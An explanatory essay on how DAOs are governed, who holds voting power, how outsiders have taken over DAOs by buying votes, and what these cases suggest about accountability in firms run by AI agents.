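# What blockchain autonomous organizations reveal about accountability in AI-run firms

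## What is a DAO, and why compare it with a company run by AI?

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that keeps its money and rules in programs on a blockchain and changes them by members' votes. The first prominent one, called The DAO, opened in April 2016 as an investment fund without fund managers. It raised about $150 million in a few weeks and failed that June when someone exploited a flaw in its code. DAOs today run lending and trading services, finance medical research, buy art and raise money for political causes. Werbach, Micheler and Kremer estimate in *Foundations of Decentralized Organizations* that DAOs manage tens of billions of dollars in assets.

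The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, says in *Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs)* (2024) that the term "DAO" does not refer to any single type of arrangement, and that many groups using it look very different from the original idea. In *Decentralized Organizations* (2025), the legal scholars Gandorfer and Micheler go further, arguing that autonomy and decentralization are mostly aspirations not yet met in practice. A group may therefore call itself a DAO without being very decentralized or autonomous, and how far it is either depends on the details of how it works.

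### How one DAO pays a bill

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. *Law and the Blockchain* (Rodrigues, 2019) explains that each computer checks a proposed entry, which is added if a majority accepts it. No bank or registrar has to vouch for the entry, and no single operator can quietly change it later. Some blockchains, of which Ethereum is the best known, store programs as well as payments. These programs, called smart contracts, hold assets and run as written whenever someone triggers them. *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (2014), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, gives the example of a customer who locks $500 in a smart contract to pay for a website. If the designer reports that the site is finished and the customer agrees, the contract releases the money. If they disagree, a judge rules after seven days.

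Ferry DAO, an invented example, runs a lending service on Ethereum. Some people deposit digital currency and others borrow it. The borrowers' fees go into a treasury, a smart contract that has grown to hold $40 million. Ferry has 10 million governance tokens, which are tradable digital units that each give the holder one vote. Anyone who buys a token becomes a member without having to apply.

Ana, a programmer, wants the DAO to pay a security firm $200,000 to check the lending code for errors. She raises the idea on a forum, where people argue about the price, and then submits a formal proposal. It contains a description in English and an instruction in code to send $200,000 in digital dollars from the treasury to the firm's address. Only the instruction runs, even if it differs from the description, so someone needs to check it.

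Most holders don't read the proposal. Some have assigned their votes to a delegate, a person or firm that votes for them while they keep the tokens. Voting stays open for five days. Ferry's quorum, the minimum number of votes needed for a decision to count, is 4 percent of all tokens, or 400,000. Of the 520,000 votes that come in, 430,000 are in favour, and three delegates cast 350,000 of those. The proposal passes, so holders of 4.3 percent of the tokens have committed everyone's money, as Ferry's rules allow. According to Rodrigues, The DAO of 2016 had a higher quorum of 20 percent, rising to 53.33 percent for a proposal to transfer all the currency it had ever received.

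The approved instruction first goes into a timelock, a program that delays it so that people can react before it takes effect. Ferry's delay is two days, long enough for an alarmed depositor to withdraw. After that, anyone can send the message that triggers the payment. The treasury contract checks that the vote passed and that the two days are over, then sends $200,000 to the firm without a treasurer's signature.

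Many DAOs are less automatic than this. Voting on the blockchain costs a fee, so many groups vote on an ordinary website and put only the result on the ledger. This is cheaper and easier to use, but *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) points out that the DAO may then fail to honour the vote. Somebody has to carry out the result, often through a multisig, a wallet that acts only when a set number of named key holders sign.

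Ferry also has a multisig with seven key holders, any four of whom can act. It holds the upgrade key, which is the power to replace or pause a smart contract after its release. Nobody can change a smart contract unless its designers allowed for it, and Gandorfer and Micheler explain that designers often do because bugs turn up, regulators object, and rigid code cannot adapt. Suppose the security firm finds an error that would let a thief empty the lending contract. A vote and a timelock would take a week, but four key holders can sign within minutes. A small group that can use this kind of power in an emergency without a prior vote of token holders is called a security council.

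The same four signatures could also replace the lending contract with one that pays every deposit to the signers. The multisig is therefore a point of control, which is a place where a person or company can change, stop, fund or cut off an organization run by software. Ferry's three big delegates are another. So is the company that hosts the website customers use to reach the lending service, though it owns no tokens and has never voted.

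### The promise of a company without managers

The people who proposed DAOs wanted something more radical than a faster way of voting. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, a journal article by Samer Hassan and Primavera De Filippi, traces the term to "decentralized autonomous corporation," which cryptocurrency enthusiasts used loosely in online forums before several writers, including Buterin, adopted it publicly in 2013.

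In *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation* (2013), Buterin observed that two centuries of industry had automated work at the bottom of the company but not its management. He asked whether automation could instead remove the managers and keep people for specialized tasks. How far a mission statement binds a company depends on how its directors and shareholders choose to interpret it. Buterin wanted to write the mission into code as a contract nobody could violate. The code would earn revenue, pay people for work and find hardware to run on "without any need for top-down human direction."

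Buterin saw that whoever owns the machine running the company's program can switch it off or rewrite it to send himself the money. He proposed spreading the company over many machines. A thousand computers might each hold a key to the company's wallet, with 501 signatures needed to spend from it. But 501 signatures of about 70 bytes each make a transaction of some 35,000 bytes, and Bitcoin's standard software refused scripts above 10,000 bytes. So Buterin turned to secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that lets computers calculate jointly on data none of them can see in full. He thought it could even run the AI algorithm the company would rely on. But the work grows with the cube of the number of machines, so ten machines need about a thousand steps and a thousand machines need about a billion. He concluded that the company should run only the core of its reasoning this way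 and leave the harder thinking to outside contractors.

By May 2014 Buterin was complaining that nobody knew what the new terms meant, so he tried to distinguish them. He described a DAO as "automation at the center, humans at the edges." The program makes the decisions and hires people for work it cannot do itself. In a decentralized organization that isn't autonomous, people make the decisions and the code enforces the procedure. He put full artificial intelligence in a separate category because it would need no people.

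Buterin admitted that the line between a program that decides and people who decide is blurry, since whoever controls all the information going into a decision in effect makes it. His test was whether members banding together to steer the organization counts as a malfunction, as it does in a DAO, or as the intended way of running it, as in a decentralized organization. This had happened once even in Bitcoin, his best example of a DAO. In 2013 its ledger split in two because two versions of its software accepted different entries as valid. The operators of the large mining pools, who supply the computing power that extends the ledger, met in a chat room and agreed to abandon one branch, and six hours later the other had overtaken it.

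By this test Ferry DAO is not a DAO, because its token holders jointly direct the money and the software carries out their decisions. The same is true of any DAO that its members steer by vote, which includes most of the organizations that now use the name.

The slogan for the promise, "code is law," began as a warning. The law professor Lessig (2000) argued in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* that software already regulates what people can do online, that programmers choose how it does so, and that the public was giving up its say by pretending there was no choice to make. The DAO made the slogan a condition of sale. Its terms, which Rodrigues reproduces, placed the entire agreement in the code at one blockchain address and added that the code controlled wherever it conflicted with any plain-language explanation.

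Some defenders of the slogan "code is law" make a more modest claim. Arvicco (2016), in *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice*, compared it to the law of gravity. A piano pushed out of a window falls whether or not the push was legal, and gravity does not excuse the person who pushed it. On this reading, a blockchain transaction is final as a matter of fact, but the courts still settle disputes over who owes what to whom. Burns (2025), in *Why Ethereum Classic Endures*, still makes a grander claim, calling the principle "a moral commitment to the permanence of truth." Arvicco's version is easier to defend. It preserves the courts' authority but leaves the practical problem of whether they can reach anyone.

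### What a company's legal form does

They usually can with an ordinary company, because the law treats it as a legal person. It can own a building, sign a lease and go to court in its own name. The law firm Ashurst describes this status as having many of the rights and obligations of a natural person. Gandorfer and Micheler stress that legal personality also lets the legal system hold an organization liable for crimes and torts (civil wrongs such as negligent injury).

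Most companies also have limited liability, which means the owners can lose what they put in but do not owe the company's debts. Rodrigues gives the example of Susan, whose nail salon owes its suppliers more than it can pay. Because Susan never registered a company, the suppliers can take her house and car. If she had registered one, they could have claimed only the salon's own property. A company's property is also protected from its owners' personal debts. If a shareholder goes bankrupt, her creditors get her shares but have no claim on the company's equipment.

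People who go into business together without registering anything form a general partnership, even if they don't mean to. The partners have joint and several liability, so a creditor can make any one of them pay the whole debt, and someone who put in $1,000 can owe millions. Partners could try to negotiate limits on their liability with each supplier, but a passer-by whom the business injures has signed no contract. Only the law can limit what owners owe to strangers. Limited liability caps what owners owe for the business's debts but gives no one immunity for a crime, so Buterin's 2013 essay was wrong to describe it as a privilege of acting with less fear of prosecution.

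The state typically grants limited liability only if organizers file a document that names them, describes the company's capital and appoints an agent to receive court papers. The DAO filed nothing, and the DAO Wiki carried a disclaimer that the tokens were not a stake in any company, public or private. In the Law Commission's view, which the law firm Wiggin quotes in *Decentralised Autonomous Organisations*, nobody opts out of national law merely by setting up a DAO. Many DAOs have since attached themselves to a conventional legal entity, such as a Cayman foundation or a Swiss association.

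Rodrigues is less sure that the law can achieve this. She argues that if an organization exists only on a blockchain and its organizers stay anonymous, the law has nothing to act on, however clear its rules are. The two positions are compatible because the first concerns whether the law applies and the second whether anyone can enforce it. Splitting accountability into four questions helps keep these issues separate.

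1. Identification: can an injured person find out who is behind the organization? A company has an entry in a register. Ferry's ledger shows every vote and payment to anyone who looks, but under wallet addresses, and a public record of what a wallet did is no record of who owns it.
2. Command: can a court order someone to act, and does that person have the power to obey? Ferry's seven key holders could stop the lending service if a judge told them to. A holder of 50 tokens could not, even under threat of prison.
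3. Payment: is there money that a claimant can actually collect? Ferry has $40 million in plain view. But no bank holds it, so a court cannot send a bank an order to hand it over, and somebody with keys or votes has to release it.
4. Punishment: does anyone stand to lose money, a licence or their liberty for what the organization did? A company can pay a fine, and its directors can go to prison. A smart contract has nothing to lose.

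An organization can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. If a company is bankrupt but has a named director, there is someone to sue, command and punish, but no money to collect. An anonymous group can have a full treasury and no identifiable person to sue.

### Why set AI-run firms beside DAOs

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, signing or paying, over many steps toward a goal. An AI-run firm is a business in which AI agents rather than human managers make the day-to-day decisions. People may have set up the firm and may own it, but none of them decides which supplier to pay. A 2026 draft bill in Delaware would create a legal entity for an AI agent to manage. An AI-run firm is in one respect closer than Ferry DAO to the corporation Buterin described in 2013, because it removes the managers, but it also gives software the harder thinking that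 he expected to leave to contractors.

DAOs can be compared with AI-run firms because promoters present both as run by software. Werbach and colleagues note that DAOs and AI both challenge the usual picture of the corporation because they could replace humans with machines. The two have also begun to merge. Balietti and colleagues describe a DAO whose AI agent analyses proposals, votes on them and can pay out the funds. AI-run firms are too new to have much of a history, but DAOs have had ten years of thefts, takeovers, emergency interventions and lawsuits, in which people who had lost money looked for someone to hold accountable.

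The comparison has limits, because a smart contract does only what it is coded to do, while an AI agent chooses actions that nobody specified in advance. After reviewing the DAO record, we will consider how much of it still applies to AI-run firms.

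## Who decides in a DAO?

Three delegates supplied most of the votes that approved Ferry DAO's payment to its security firm. In most of the real DAOs that researchers have measured, a few wallets can similarly settle almost any vote. Some of the most valuable things associated with a DAO, such as its website and name, may belong to a company that the voters do not control.

### How few people make a majority

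The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of addresses that together hold more than half of the voting power. Suppose Ferry's holders have assigned 1 million votes, and the six largest delegates have 160,000, 110,000, 80,000, 70,000, 50,000 and 40,000 of them. The top five have 470,000 votes together, and the sixth brings the total to 510,000, so Ferry's coefficient is 6. But only 520,000 votes were cast on the security contract. The two largest delegates had 270,000 between them, more than half of that, so they could have decided it without anyone else.

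Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs*, calculated the smallest number of delegates who together controlled a majority of the voting power in each of 21 DAOs that vote directly on Ethereum, as of 31 January 2023. They left out wallets belonging to exchanges and smart contracts, since usually no single user controls the tokens in them. Fewer than ten delegates controlled a majority in 17 of the DAOs, and three or fewer did in 12 of those.

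| DAO | Token holders | Holders who make a majority | Delegates who make a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniswap | 368,193 | 30 | 11 |
| Compound | 208,049 | 25 | 6 |
| ENS | 64,290 | 94 | 19 |
| Fei | 14,117 | 7 | 12 |
| Strike | 9,931 | 1 | 1 |
| Braintrust | 3,962 | 11 | 1 |

They also calculated the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It was 0.992 among Uniswap's token holders, compared with 0.7 to 0.85 for wealth in most countries. But it can mislead when there are few people to compare. Strike's four delegates had a Gini of 0.667, which looks more equal than most countries, yet one of them controlled a majority.

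These counts are approximate because they treat each address as a separate holder. Someone who spreads tokens over ten wallets is counted as ten holders, which makes a DAO seem less concentrated than it is. Some delegates also mostly represent one large holder, often themselves, rather than many supporters. At Compound, Fei and Uniswap, delegates who drew less than half of their votes from any one holder had only about 10 percent or less of the voting power. At ENS, Gitcoin and Hop, such delegates had about half. Feichtinger and colleagues saw a slight trend toward wider distribution over time.

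Turnout is low as well. In a review chapter, Balietti and colleagues cite a study by Cong and co-authors for an average turnout of about 6.3 percent in DAOs, against 70 to 80 percent in traditional corporations. Across 342 DAOs, Cong's team found that voters with more than 5 percent of the votes on a proposal controlled 76.2 percent of the voting power. However, measured turnout depends heavily on what one counts. ENS, which sells readable names for Ethereum addresses, made people choose a delegate when they claimed their free tokens. On average, about 60 percent of its token holders either voted or had a delegate who did.

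Some of the large voters are the people who built the organization. In *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues (2023) studied 35,124 proposals made between November 2020 and December 2022 in 872 DAOs that vote on Snapshot, the website that hosts most votes held off the blockchain. They counted someone as a contributor if that person's wallet owned the DAO's blockchain domain name, administered its Snapshot page or had published its smart contracts. Contributors on average cast more than half of the votes in at least 7.54 percent of the DAOs, but in the median DAO they cast 4.26 percent.

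The 7.54 percent includes contributors to any DAO, so a developer from one project who votes in another adds to it. Kitzler and colleagues also ran a stricter test that counted only people who voted in a DAO they had helped to build. These insiders decided at least one proposal on their own in 178 DAOs, and 2,100 proposals in total, about 6 percent. So insiders usually don't decide the vote by themselves. But the method identifies only wallets with a visible link to a project, and insiders can hide by voting from a different wallet, so the researchers treat their figures as a minimum.

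They then looked at whether token ownership changed before votes. For 8,116 proposals, they kept every voter's choice fixed and recalculated the result using the voter's token holdings on each of the previous 100 days. In 1,202 cases (14.81 percent), the winning option changed at least once. These changes became more frequent as the vote approached, which suggests that people were buying tokens to win but doesn't prove it. People trade tokens for many reasons, and the 1,202 cases include changes that happened three months before the vote. But outsiders have bought votes to take over a DAO, as the next section describes.

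### How voting rules shrink the electorate

Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* that voting rules worsen the concentration of power, which researchers have usually blamed on the cost of voting, apathy and a few rich holders. They read the contracts of 48 active Ethereum DAOs that had large treasuries and were open to anyone who acquired a token. Using balances from 1 September 2025, they found that ten holders had more than half of the voting power in 39 of the 48. They examined the rules for registration, staking and delegation, each of which DAOs had a sensible reason to adopt.

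Some of a DAO's tokens shouldn't carry votes. Its treasury holds tokens that belong to nobody in particular, and staff may hold tokens they have not yet earned. Because all tokens are identical, the voting contract cannot distinguish them from other tokens. So 36 of the 48 DAOs count a wallet's tokens only after the holder registers it, often by naming a delegate, who can be the holder themselves. If a treasury contract has no registration function, its tokens are not counted.

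Most ordinary holders stay out too. On average, holders had registered only 21 percent of eligible tokens, and in 32 of the 36 DAOs they had registered less than half. Ferry, with 1 million votes assigned out of 10 million tokens, would be below average but not unusual. Someone could control it with just over 500,000 votes rather than 5 million. Some people don't understand that they have to register. At ENS, Feichtinger and colleagues found that almost 30 percent of the votes on an average day came from accounts with no voting power, probably because their owners had not delegated to themselves.

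Many of the missing tokens are on exchanges. A customer who buys tokens through Binance, the largest exchange, often leaves them in Binance's wallet and so cannot vote with them. On average, such exchanges hold over 10 percent of the eligible tokens, and automated trading and lending contracts hold another 3.5 percent. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, these exchanges and contracts hold more tokens than people have registered to vote.

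Abolishing registration could make this worse. When Binance registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, an outcry led it to withdraw and call the registration a mistake. Lido, another large DAO, doesn't require voters to register, and Binance is the largest holder of its tokens. According to Pahari and colleagues, Binance could guarantee the outcome of Lido's votes. They would prefer to let an exchange register and then divide the votes among its customers, much as some stockbrokers' clients can now vote on shares the broker technically holds.

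Staking means locking tokens in a contract so that their owner cannot sell them for a while. Fifteen of the DAOs require it before a holder can vote, to stop anyone from buying tokens, voting and selling them straight afterwards. None of the DAOs that required staking had suffered a takeover of that kind, so it seems to do its job. But it also pushes votes toward middlemen, and Curve, a trading service, shows how:

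1. Curve shares its profits according to voting power, and a holder gets more voting power by locking tokens for longer, up to four years.
2. A holder who wants the largest share of the profits but doesn't want to wait four years gives the tokens to a service called Convex.
3. Convex locks the tokens for the longest period and keeps renewing the lock.
4. The holder receives a substitute token that earns the profits, less a fee, and can be sold at any time.
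5. Convex keeps the votes.

Convex now controls 53 percent of the voting power at Curve and 46 percent at Frax. Similar services control 57 percent at Angle and 65 percent at Balancer. The lock was meant to give votes to committed owners, but many of the votes have gone to businesses whose customers wanted to avoid that commitment.

Delegation is meant to help people who have no time to follow every proposal. In most DAOs a wallet can assign its votes to only one delegate, so a large holder cannot split them. In a fifth of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, the ten largest delegates' share of the voting power was over 5 percentage points higher than that of the ten largest direct voters. At Gitcoin the gap was 19.5 points. But in about 40 percent of the DAOs with delegation there was hardly any difference, and at Fei, as the table shows, seven holders owned a majority, while it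 took twelve delegates to control a majority. The case against delegation is therefore weaker than the case against registration and staking.

Pahari and colleagues also didn't observe the same DAO with and without a given rule. Registration excludes a great many tokens from voting, but their owners might not have voted anyway.

### Power outside the vote

A DAO's treasury contract can act on the result of a vote, but a domain registrar or a social media company takes instructions from whoever owns the account. If a DAO votes to take over a website, somebody still has to hand over the password. Trademarks likewise belong to the person or company that registered them.

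A foundation can have a similar advantage with money. In 2023 token holders of Arbitrum, a network that processes Ethereum transactions more cheaply, voted on a plan that Kitzler and colleagues describe as channelling tokens worth $1 billion into the organization's own treasury. The Arbitrum Foundation, a legal entity set up to act for the DAO, began spending some of the tokens before the vote ended, and backed down after a public outcry. Because the foundation could already spend the tokens, the holders influenced it by complaining rather than by voting.

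The longest fight over assets that token holders' votes don't control has been at Aave, a lending service. Its token holders control the smart contracts and collect the fees those contracts charge. Aave Labs, the founder's company, has run aave.com since the service began. In December 2025 delegates discovered that Aave Labs had changed the website's currency-swapping feature to send the fees to a wallet it controlled instead of the DAO's treasury. Coinspeaker's *Aave Community Pushes Back on Brand Control Proposal* gives an estimate of up to $10 million a year for those fees.

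Ernesto Boado co-founded BGD Labs, a development firm that worked for the DAO and maintained some of its code repositories. Boado (2025), in *[ARFC] $AAVE token alignment. Phase 1*, proposed that the DAO take control of Aave's web domains, social media accounts, naming rights and code repositories through a legal entity. He wrote the draft on 21 December as a request for comments. Aave Labs submitted it for a vote the next day, and voting ran from 23 to 26 December.

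The proposal lost, with 3.5 percent of votes in favour, 55.3 percent against and 41.2 percent abstaining. In the forum thread, *[ARFC] $AAVE token alignment. Phase 1*, Boado complained that Aave Labs had not asked him whether the draft was ready. Only tokens already in a voting wallet when the proposal appeared counted, so people who kept theirs on exchanges could not move them in time. Boado estimated from public records that 600,000 to 700,000 of the 994,000 votes against came from a single cluster of addresses around Aave Labs, though he invited corrections.

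If Boado is right, Aave Labs had a large say in a vote on its own assets. But removing the whole cluster would still leave roughly 300,000 to 400,000 votes against and only 63,000 in favour. Abstentions would then have been the largest group, and some of those who abstained objected to the process or the timing. Others in the thread defended the result. One delegate pointed out that turnout was among the highest in Aave's history and most of the DAO's income came from the lending contracts, whoever ran the website. Aave's founder said he had not voted with the $15 million in tokens he had recently bought.

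Boado's proposal would not have transferred anything by itself, even if it had passed. The DAO had no legal entity ready to own a trademark, and the proposal had to include taking legal advice in case the current owners refused. Everything the holders have obtained since then has come through negotiation. In *[TEMP CHECK] Aave Will Win Framework*, from February 2026, Aave Labs offered to send the DAO all the revenue from its Aave-branded products. In a revised version, Aave Labs committed to protecting the brand but left its governance to a separate proposal. Jones (2026), in *Aave proposes Cayman foundation for DAO intellectual property*, describes a plan from October for a memberless Cayman Islands foundation that would hold the intellectual property. The DAO would gain control of the trademarks, domains and code in later phases.

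At Abracadabra, the people running the organization also cast the deciding votes. Abracadabra issued MIM, a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar, and holders of its SPELL token governed the organization. In 2023 its team wanted a legal entity to represent the DAO in dealings with other firms. The Block's *Breaking the DeFi spell* (2023) reported that the team assured holders they would still govern "every crucial decision."

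Abracadabra's DAO had a quorum of 3 billion tokens. The votes from December 2024 and January 2025 listed on DefiLlama's *Magic Internet Money* page drew between 3 billion and 9 billion, so the quorum was within reach. In June 2026, 0xmerlin.eth posted *Proposal for the Strategic Transition and Stewardship of Abracadabra and $SPELL*, which offered to hand the treasury and daily operations to a new group led by a firm called Anubis. The new group would report to the DAO, which would remain the governing body. Only two voters took part, and the proposal passed with 5.51 billion votes in favour and none against.

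Harrison (2026), in *Abracadabra blames hacks for shutdown amid 'looting' claims*, reports that in July someone moved about $8.3 million out of wallets that Abracadabra controlled, without any public explanation. A proposal to close down in late September blamed a series of hacks. It listed $900,000 in assets available to MIM holders against 22 million MIM, or about four cents each, and did not mention the $8.3 million. If all of that money had still been there and available to MIM holders, about 42 cents would have backed each MIM. The commentator Mikko Ohtamaa called the episode "treasury looting."

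The September proposal drew about 100 million votes and failed for lack of a quorum. The October version was identical except that it lowered the quorum to 300 million tokens, worth about $26,000. Harrison (2026), in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*, found that two addresses cast 396 million votes in total. Someone with access to an address labelled as the MIM treasury cast 296 million of those. The proposal's author cast the other 100 million, after buying nearly all of those tokens with funds that came mostly from the same treasury address.

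The proposal's author argued that the old quorum was "totally irrelevant" because only about 1 billion SPELL existed. If that figure was right, the quorum could never have been met. But two voters had cast more than five times that number in June, and Harrison does not explain the difference. Nobody could change the quorum on the Snapshot page because former team members who could not be reached still held the administrator's keys. The closure passed under a rule set out in the proposal itself, though Snapshot still displays it as rejected.

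The author also justified closing quickly by saying that users might otherwise force a liquidation through the courts. Someone in charge evidently thought the law could reach Abracadabra, regardless of what Snapshot displayed.

### Are shareholder votes any better?

One could fairly reply that voting power is just as concentrated in companies. Most give one vote per share, and founders and investment funds often own enough shares to decide a shareholder vote. A Nakamoto coefficient of 1 would be unsurprising at a company whose founder kept most of the shares. Turnout is much higher in companies, but a small shareholder who votes against a founder with 60 percent of the shares still loses.

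Company law, by contrast, controls the people in charge through legal duties as well as votes. Directors must take reasonable care and put the company's interests before their own. If they break these duties, the company can sue, and shareholders can often sue on its behalf when the board will not. In Delaware, a controlling shareholder can owe duties as well. Ordinary shareholders are mostly free to vote selfishly, partly because directors are bound by these duties.

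A large token holder may have as much power as a board of directors without any settled duty to use it for the other holders. The same is true of a delegate, who may vote on behalf of thousands of strangers while owning no tokens. Partners in a general partnership owe duties to one another, so a court that treated a DAO as a partnership might impose some duties on large holders and delegates. But a claimant would first have to persuade the court that the DAO was a partnership and that the holder or delegate was a partner.

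A company director who redirected $10 million a year from the company's website to another business he owned would normally have to disclose the conflict and get approval from people who had no stake in it, or risk being sued. In the Aave dispute, Aave Labs could reply to the token holders that it ran the website itself and owed them nothing for using it. The holders would have to establish that a duty existed before they could argue about whether Aave Labs had broken it.

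Companies also have more ordinary protections that many DAOs lack. A company generally cannot vote with its own shares, but Pahari and colleagues found treasury tokens registered to vote in one DAO and unearned tokens registered in five. Without the votes from the treasury address, Abracadabra's October proposal would have had 100 million votes, a third of even the reduced quorum. A company's articles often cap the number of shares it can issue. Nineteen of the 48 DAOs have no total or yearly limit on creating new tokens, so a majority can dilute everyone else. A company director can go to prison for trading on inside information, but Cong and co-authors, as reported by Balietti and colleagues, found that the people who managed DAO proposals earned 9.5 percent more than the market by doing so.

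Unlike most shareholders, token holders can see votes and payments as they happen. Within weeks, Boado could estimate how Aave Labs had voted, and outsiders noticed the transfers from Abracadabra's wallets within a day. But neither discovery let holders reverse what had happened. A holder who objects to a delegate's vote can reassign her voting power before the next proposal or sell her tokens, though they may have lost value.

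## How do outsiders take over a DAO by vote?

When a disappointed holder sells her tokens, the buyer gets her votes. Someone with enough money can therefore buy a majority, propose that the DAO hand over its assets, and approve the proposal. This is called a governance attack. The smart contracts carry out the result of a valid vote, so the attacker doesn't have to break into anything.

Attackers used the method several times in 2026. In July a hostile vote cost BonkDAO, which manages funds for holders of the BONK token, about $20 million. Term Finance, a lending service, lost about $8.5 million in August. In September an attacker took over two services on the Neutron blockchain. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* describes a fourth case, from October, in which about $1 million of users' collateral moved after a last-minute vote. That account comes from a single pseudonymous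 researcher.

### Why the votes are so cheap

A company with $9.5 million in the bank and no debts would not normally sell for $20,200. Its shareholders have a claim on the money, so they would refuse that price, and if a few accepted, other buyers would bid more. A governance token often gives its holder no such claim. Ferry's token holders control the lending contracts, but the deposits inside belong to the depositors. Honest token holders can't take this money, so it adds little to the token's price. But anyone who gains control of the contracts by vote can rewrite them to take the deposits.

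The attacker also doesn't need most of the tokens. Turnout is so low that the attacker only has to meet the quorum and outvote the few holders who take part.

Thin trading can help or hinder an attacker. If few tokens are for sale, a large order pushes the price up, which protects a DAO whose holders want to keep their tokens. But when a project is fading, its holders are glad to find a buyer, and few still read proposals. Neutron's developers had put it into long-term maintenance earlier in 2026. Its token had lost most of its appeal, but the services built on it still held millions of dollars of other people's money. A DAO does not have to be obscure to be worth attacking, as BonkDAO shows, since its BONK token trades on large exchanges.

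Finally, Ferry's treasury contract carries out the result of a vote automatically and has no way to refuse. Someone who wins a shareholder vote still needs directors to approve a payment and a bank to make it, and any of them can refuse or call a lawyer.

### What an attacker gains

An attacker's profit depends on three amounts:

gain = (value within reach × share removed before anyone intervenes) − net cost of the votes

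An attacker's net cost is the price paid for the tokens minus what they sell for afterwards. Suppose Ferry's tokens trade at $3 and an attacker wants enough to outvote the 520,000 tokens usually voted. Buying that many pushes the average price to $5, for a total of $2.6 million. After the theft, the attacker sells them at 50 cents each and recovers $260,000, which leaves a net cost of $2.34 million. If the attacker empties the $40 million treasury, the gain is $37.66 million. If Ferry's key holders stop the payments after 5 percent has gone, the attacker has taken $2 million and lost $340,000 overall. The attacker breaks even at just under 6 percent of the treasury.

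The break-even point was far lower at Neutron, a blockchain in the linked Cosmos family, where token holders could vote to change the programs running on it. Toon (2026), in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, reports that they passed a proposal called "AI Agent Takeover," though nothing in Toon's account suggests that an AI agent was involved. The votes reportedly cost $20,199, and the proposal gave the attacker control of two services. Astroport, a trading service, held $4.9 million in its contracts, and Drop, which issues tradable substitutes for locked tokens, held $4.4 million.

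Someone then paused Neutron, which trapped an estimated $5 million there. The attacker had already moved 1.2 million ATOM, worth over $2.2 million, to the Cosmos Hub, the family's main blockchain, which uses ATOM as its own currency. The Hub's validators, whose computers add new entries to its ledger, agreed to stop the entire network. A further $300,000 was in transit and due to be refunded. About $1.8 million had reached Ethereum, where neither pause could freeze it.

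The Hub itself had no flaw, but its users could not make payments for more than 24 hours. According to White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, the validators used the pause to move 1.73 million ATOM from the attacker into a multisig controlled by a group of the companies that run validators. Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026) gives the amount as 1.23 million, which fits better with Toon's figures for the rest of the money.

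The attack on Term Finance cost even less. According to Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026), someone spent about $951 on enough tokens to control the votes over Term's strategy vaults, which are pools of users' money, and drained $8.5 million. The $951 figure comes from one trade-press article, so it is less certain than the size of the loss. Term Labs, the company behind the service, had the power to override the voters, but it closed one type of vault to new deposits and revoked the voting roles only after the attack.

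| | Neutron | Term Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Value within reach | $9.5 million | at least $8.5 million |
| Amount removed | $1.8 million (19 percent) | $8.5 million |
| Price of the votes | $20,200 | about $951 |
| Gain if the tokens became worthless | $1.78 million | about $8.5 million |
| Gain per dollar spent | $88 | about $8,900 |

The two pauses saved users about four-fifths of the money at Neutron but did little to deter the next attacker. The attack would have been unprofitable only if people had stopped it before the attacker removed 0.2 percent of the assets.

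In an early case, in April 2022, an attacker took over Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar, by borrowing enough assets to control the vote. Some lending services on Ethereum offer flash loans, which need no collateral because the borrower must repay within the same transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the whole transaction is undone, so the lender risks very little. Beanstalk gave votes to anyone with assets deposited at that moment, and a two-thirds majority could put any proposal at least a day old into effect immediately. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion, deposited it to get that majority, passed a proposal that was already a day old, took the deposits and repaid the loan, all in one transaction.

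Beanstalk counted about $77 million in stolen assets. Reports often give $182 million, but that figure includes the project's own currency, which collapsed. The attacker never had to own a majority stake. The net cost was a loan fee and a small deposit, with no risk of being left with worthless tokens.

### Is winning a vote theft?

One can reasonably argue that such a takeover isn't theft. The DAO sold votes to anyone who wanted them and published its rules, so its members knew, or could have found out, that a majority could move the money. Companies often change hands in hostile takeovers, and bidders aren't arrested for buying shares from willing sellers.

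But a successful bidder cannot transfer the company's bank balance to himself, because the people he appoints are still bound by directors' duties. He can have the company pay a dividend, but everyone who holds the same class of shares then gets the same amount per share. The money taken at Neutron and Beanstalk came from users' deposits, which a company could not lawfully have paid out as a dividend. Depositors who accept that voters may change the interest rate have not thereby agreed to let them keep the deposits.

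Compound is a lending service with 10 million governance tokens. In July 2024, a group called the Golden Boys, led by an investor known as Humpy, proposed that Compound's DAO put 499,000 of its own tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment vault the group had designed. Earlier, smaller versions of the plan had not passed, but this one, Proposal 289, passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636.

Opponents called it a governance attack because the Golden Boys would have controlled the vault and much of the support came from tokens that looked newly acquired. Humpy's side said it wanted to earn a return on idle tokens and had won a public vote. The economics partly support this account. At the same price, the tokens behind the winning votes were worth about $33 million, more than the money at stake. Their owners would have lost heavily if the market had treated the vote as a robbery, whereas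 the Neutron attacker could afford to lose its tokens.

The two sides negotiated a settlement while the proposal was still waiting in Compound's timelock, so no court had to choose between these accounts. Humpy dropped the proposal in return for support for a plan to pay 30 percent of Compound's reserves each year to people who staked their tokens. The DAO had bargained with a person some members accused of attempted theft, and a minority's loud objections had overturned a vote that other members considered legitimate.

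The closest prosecution to a takeover by vote concerns Mango Markets, a DAO-run trading and lending service on the Solana blockchain. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate the price of Mango's token. He then borrowed about $110 million of other users' assets against his inflated position and did not intend to pay it back. His lawyers said at trial that he had put $13 million at risk and that the profit was never certain (Axios, *Crypto trader's defense says Mango Markets was a trade, not theft*, 2024).

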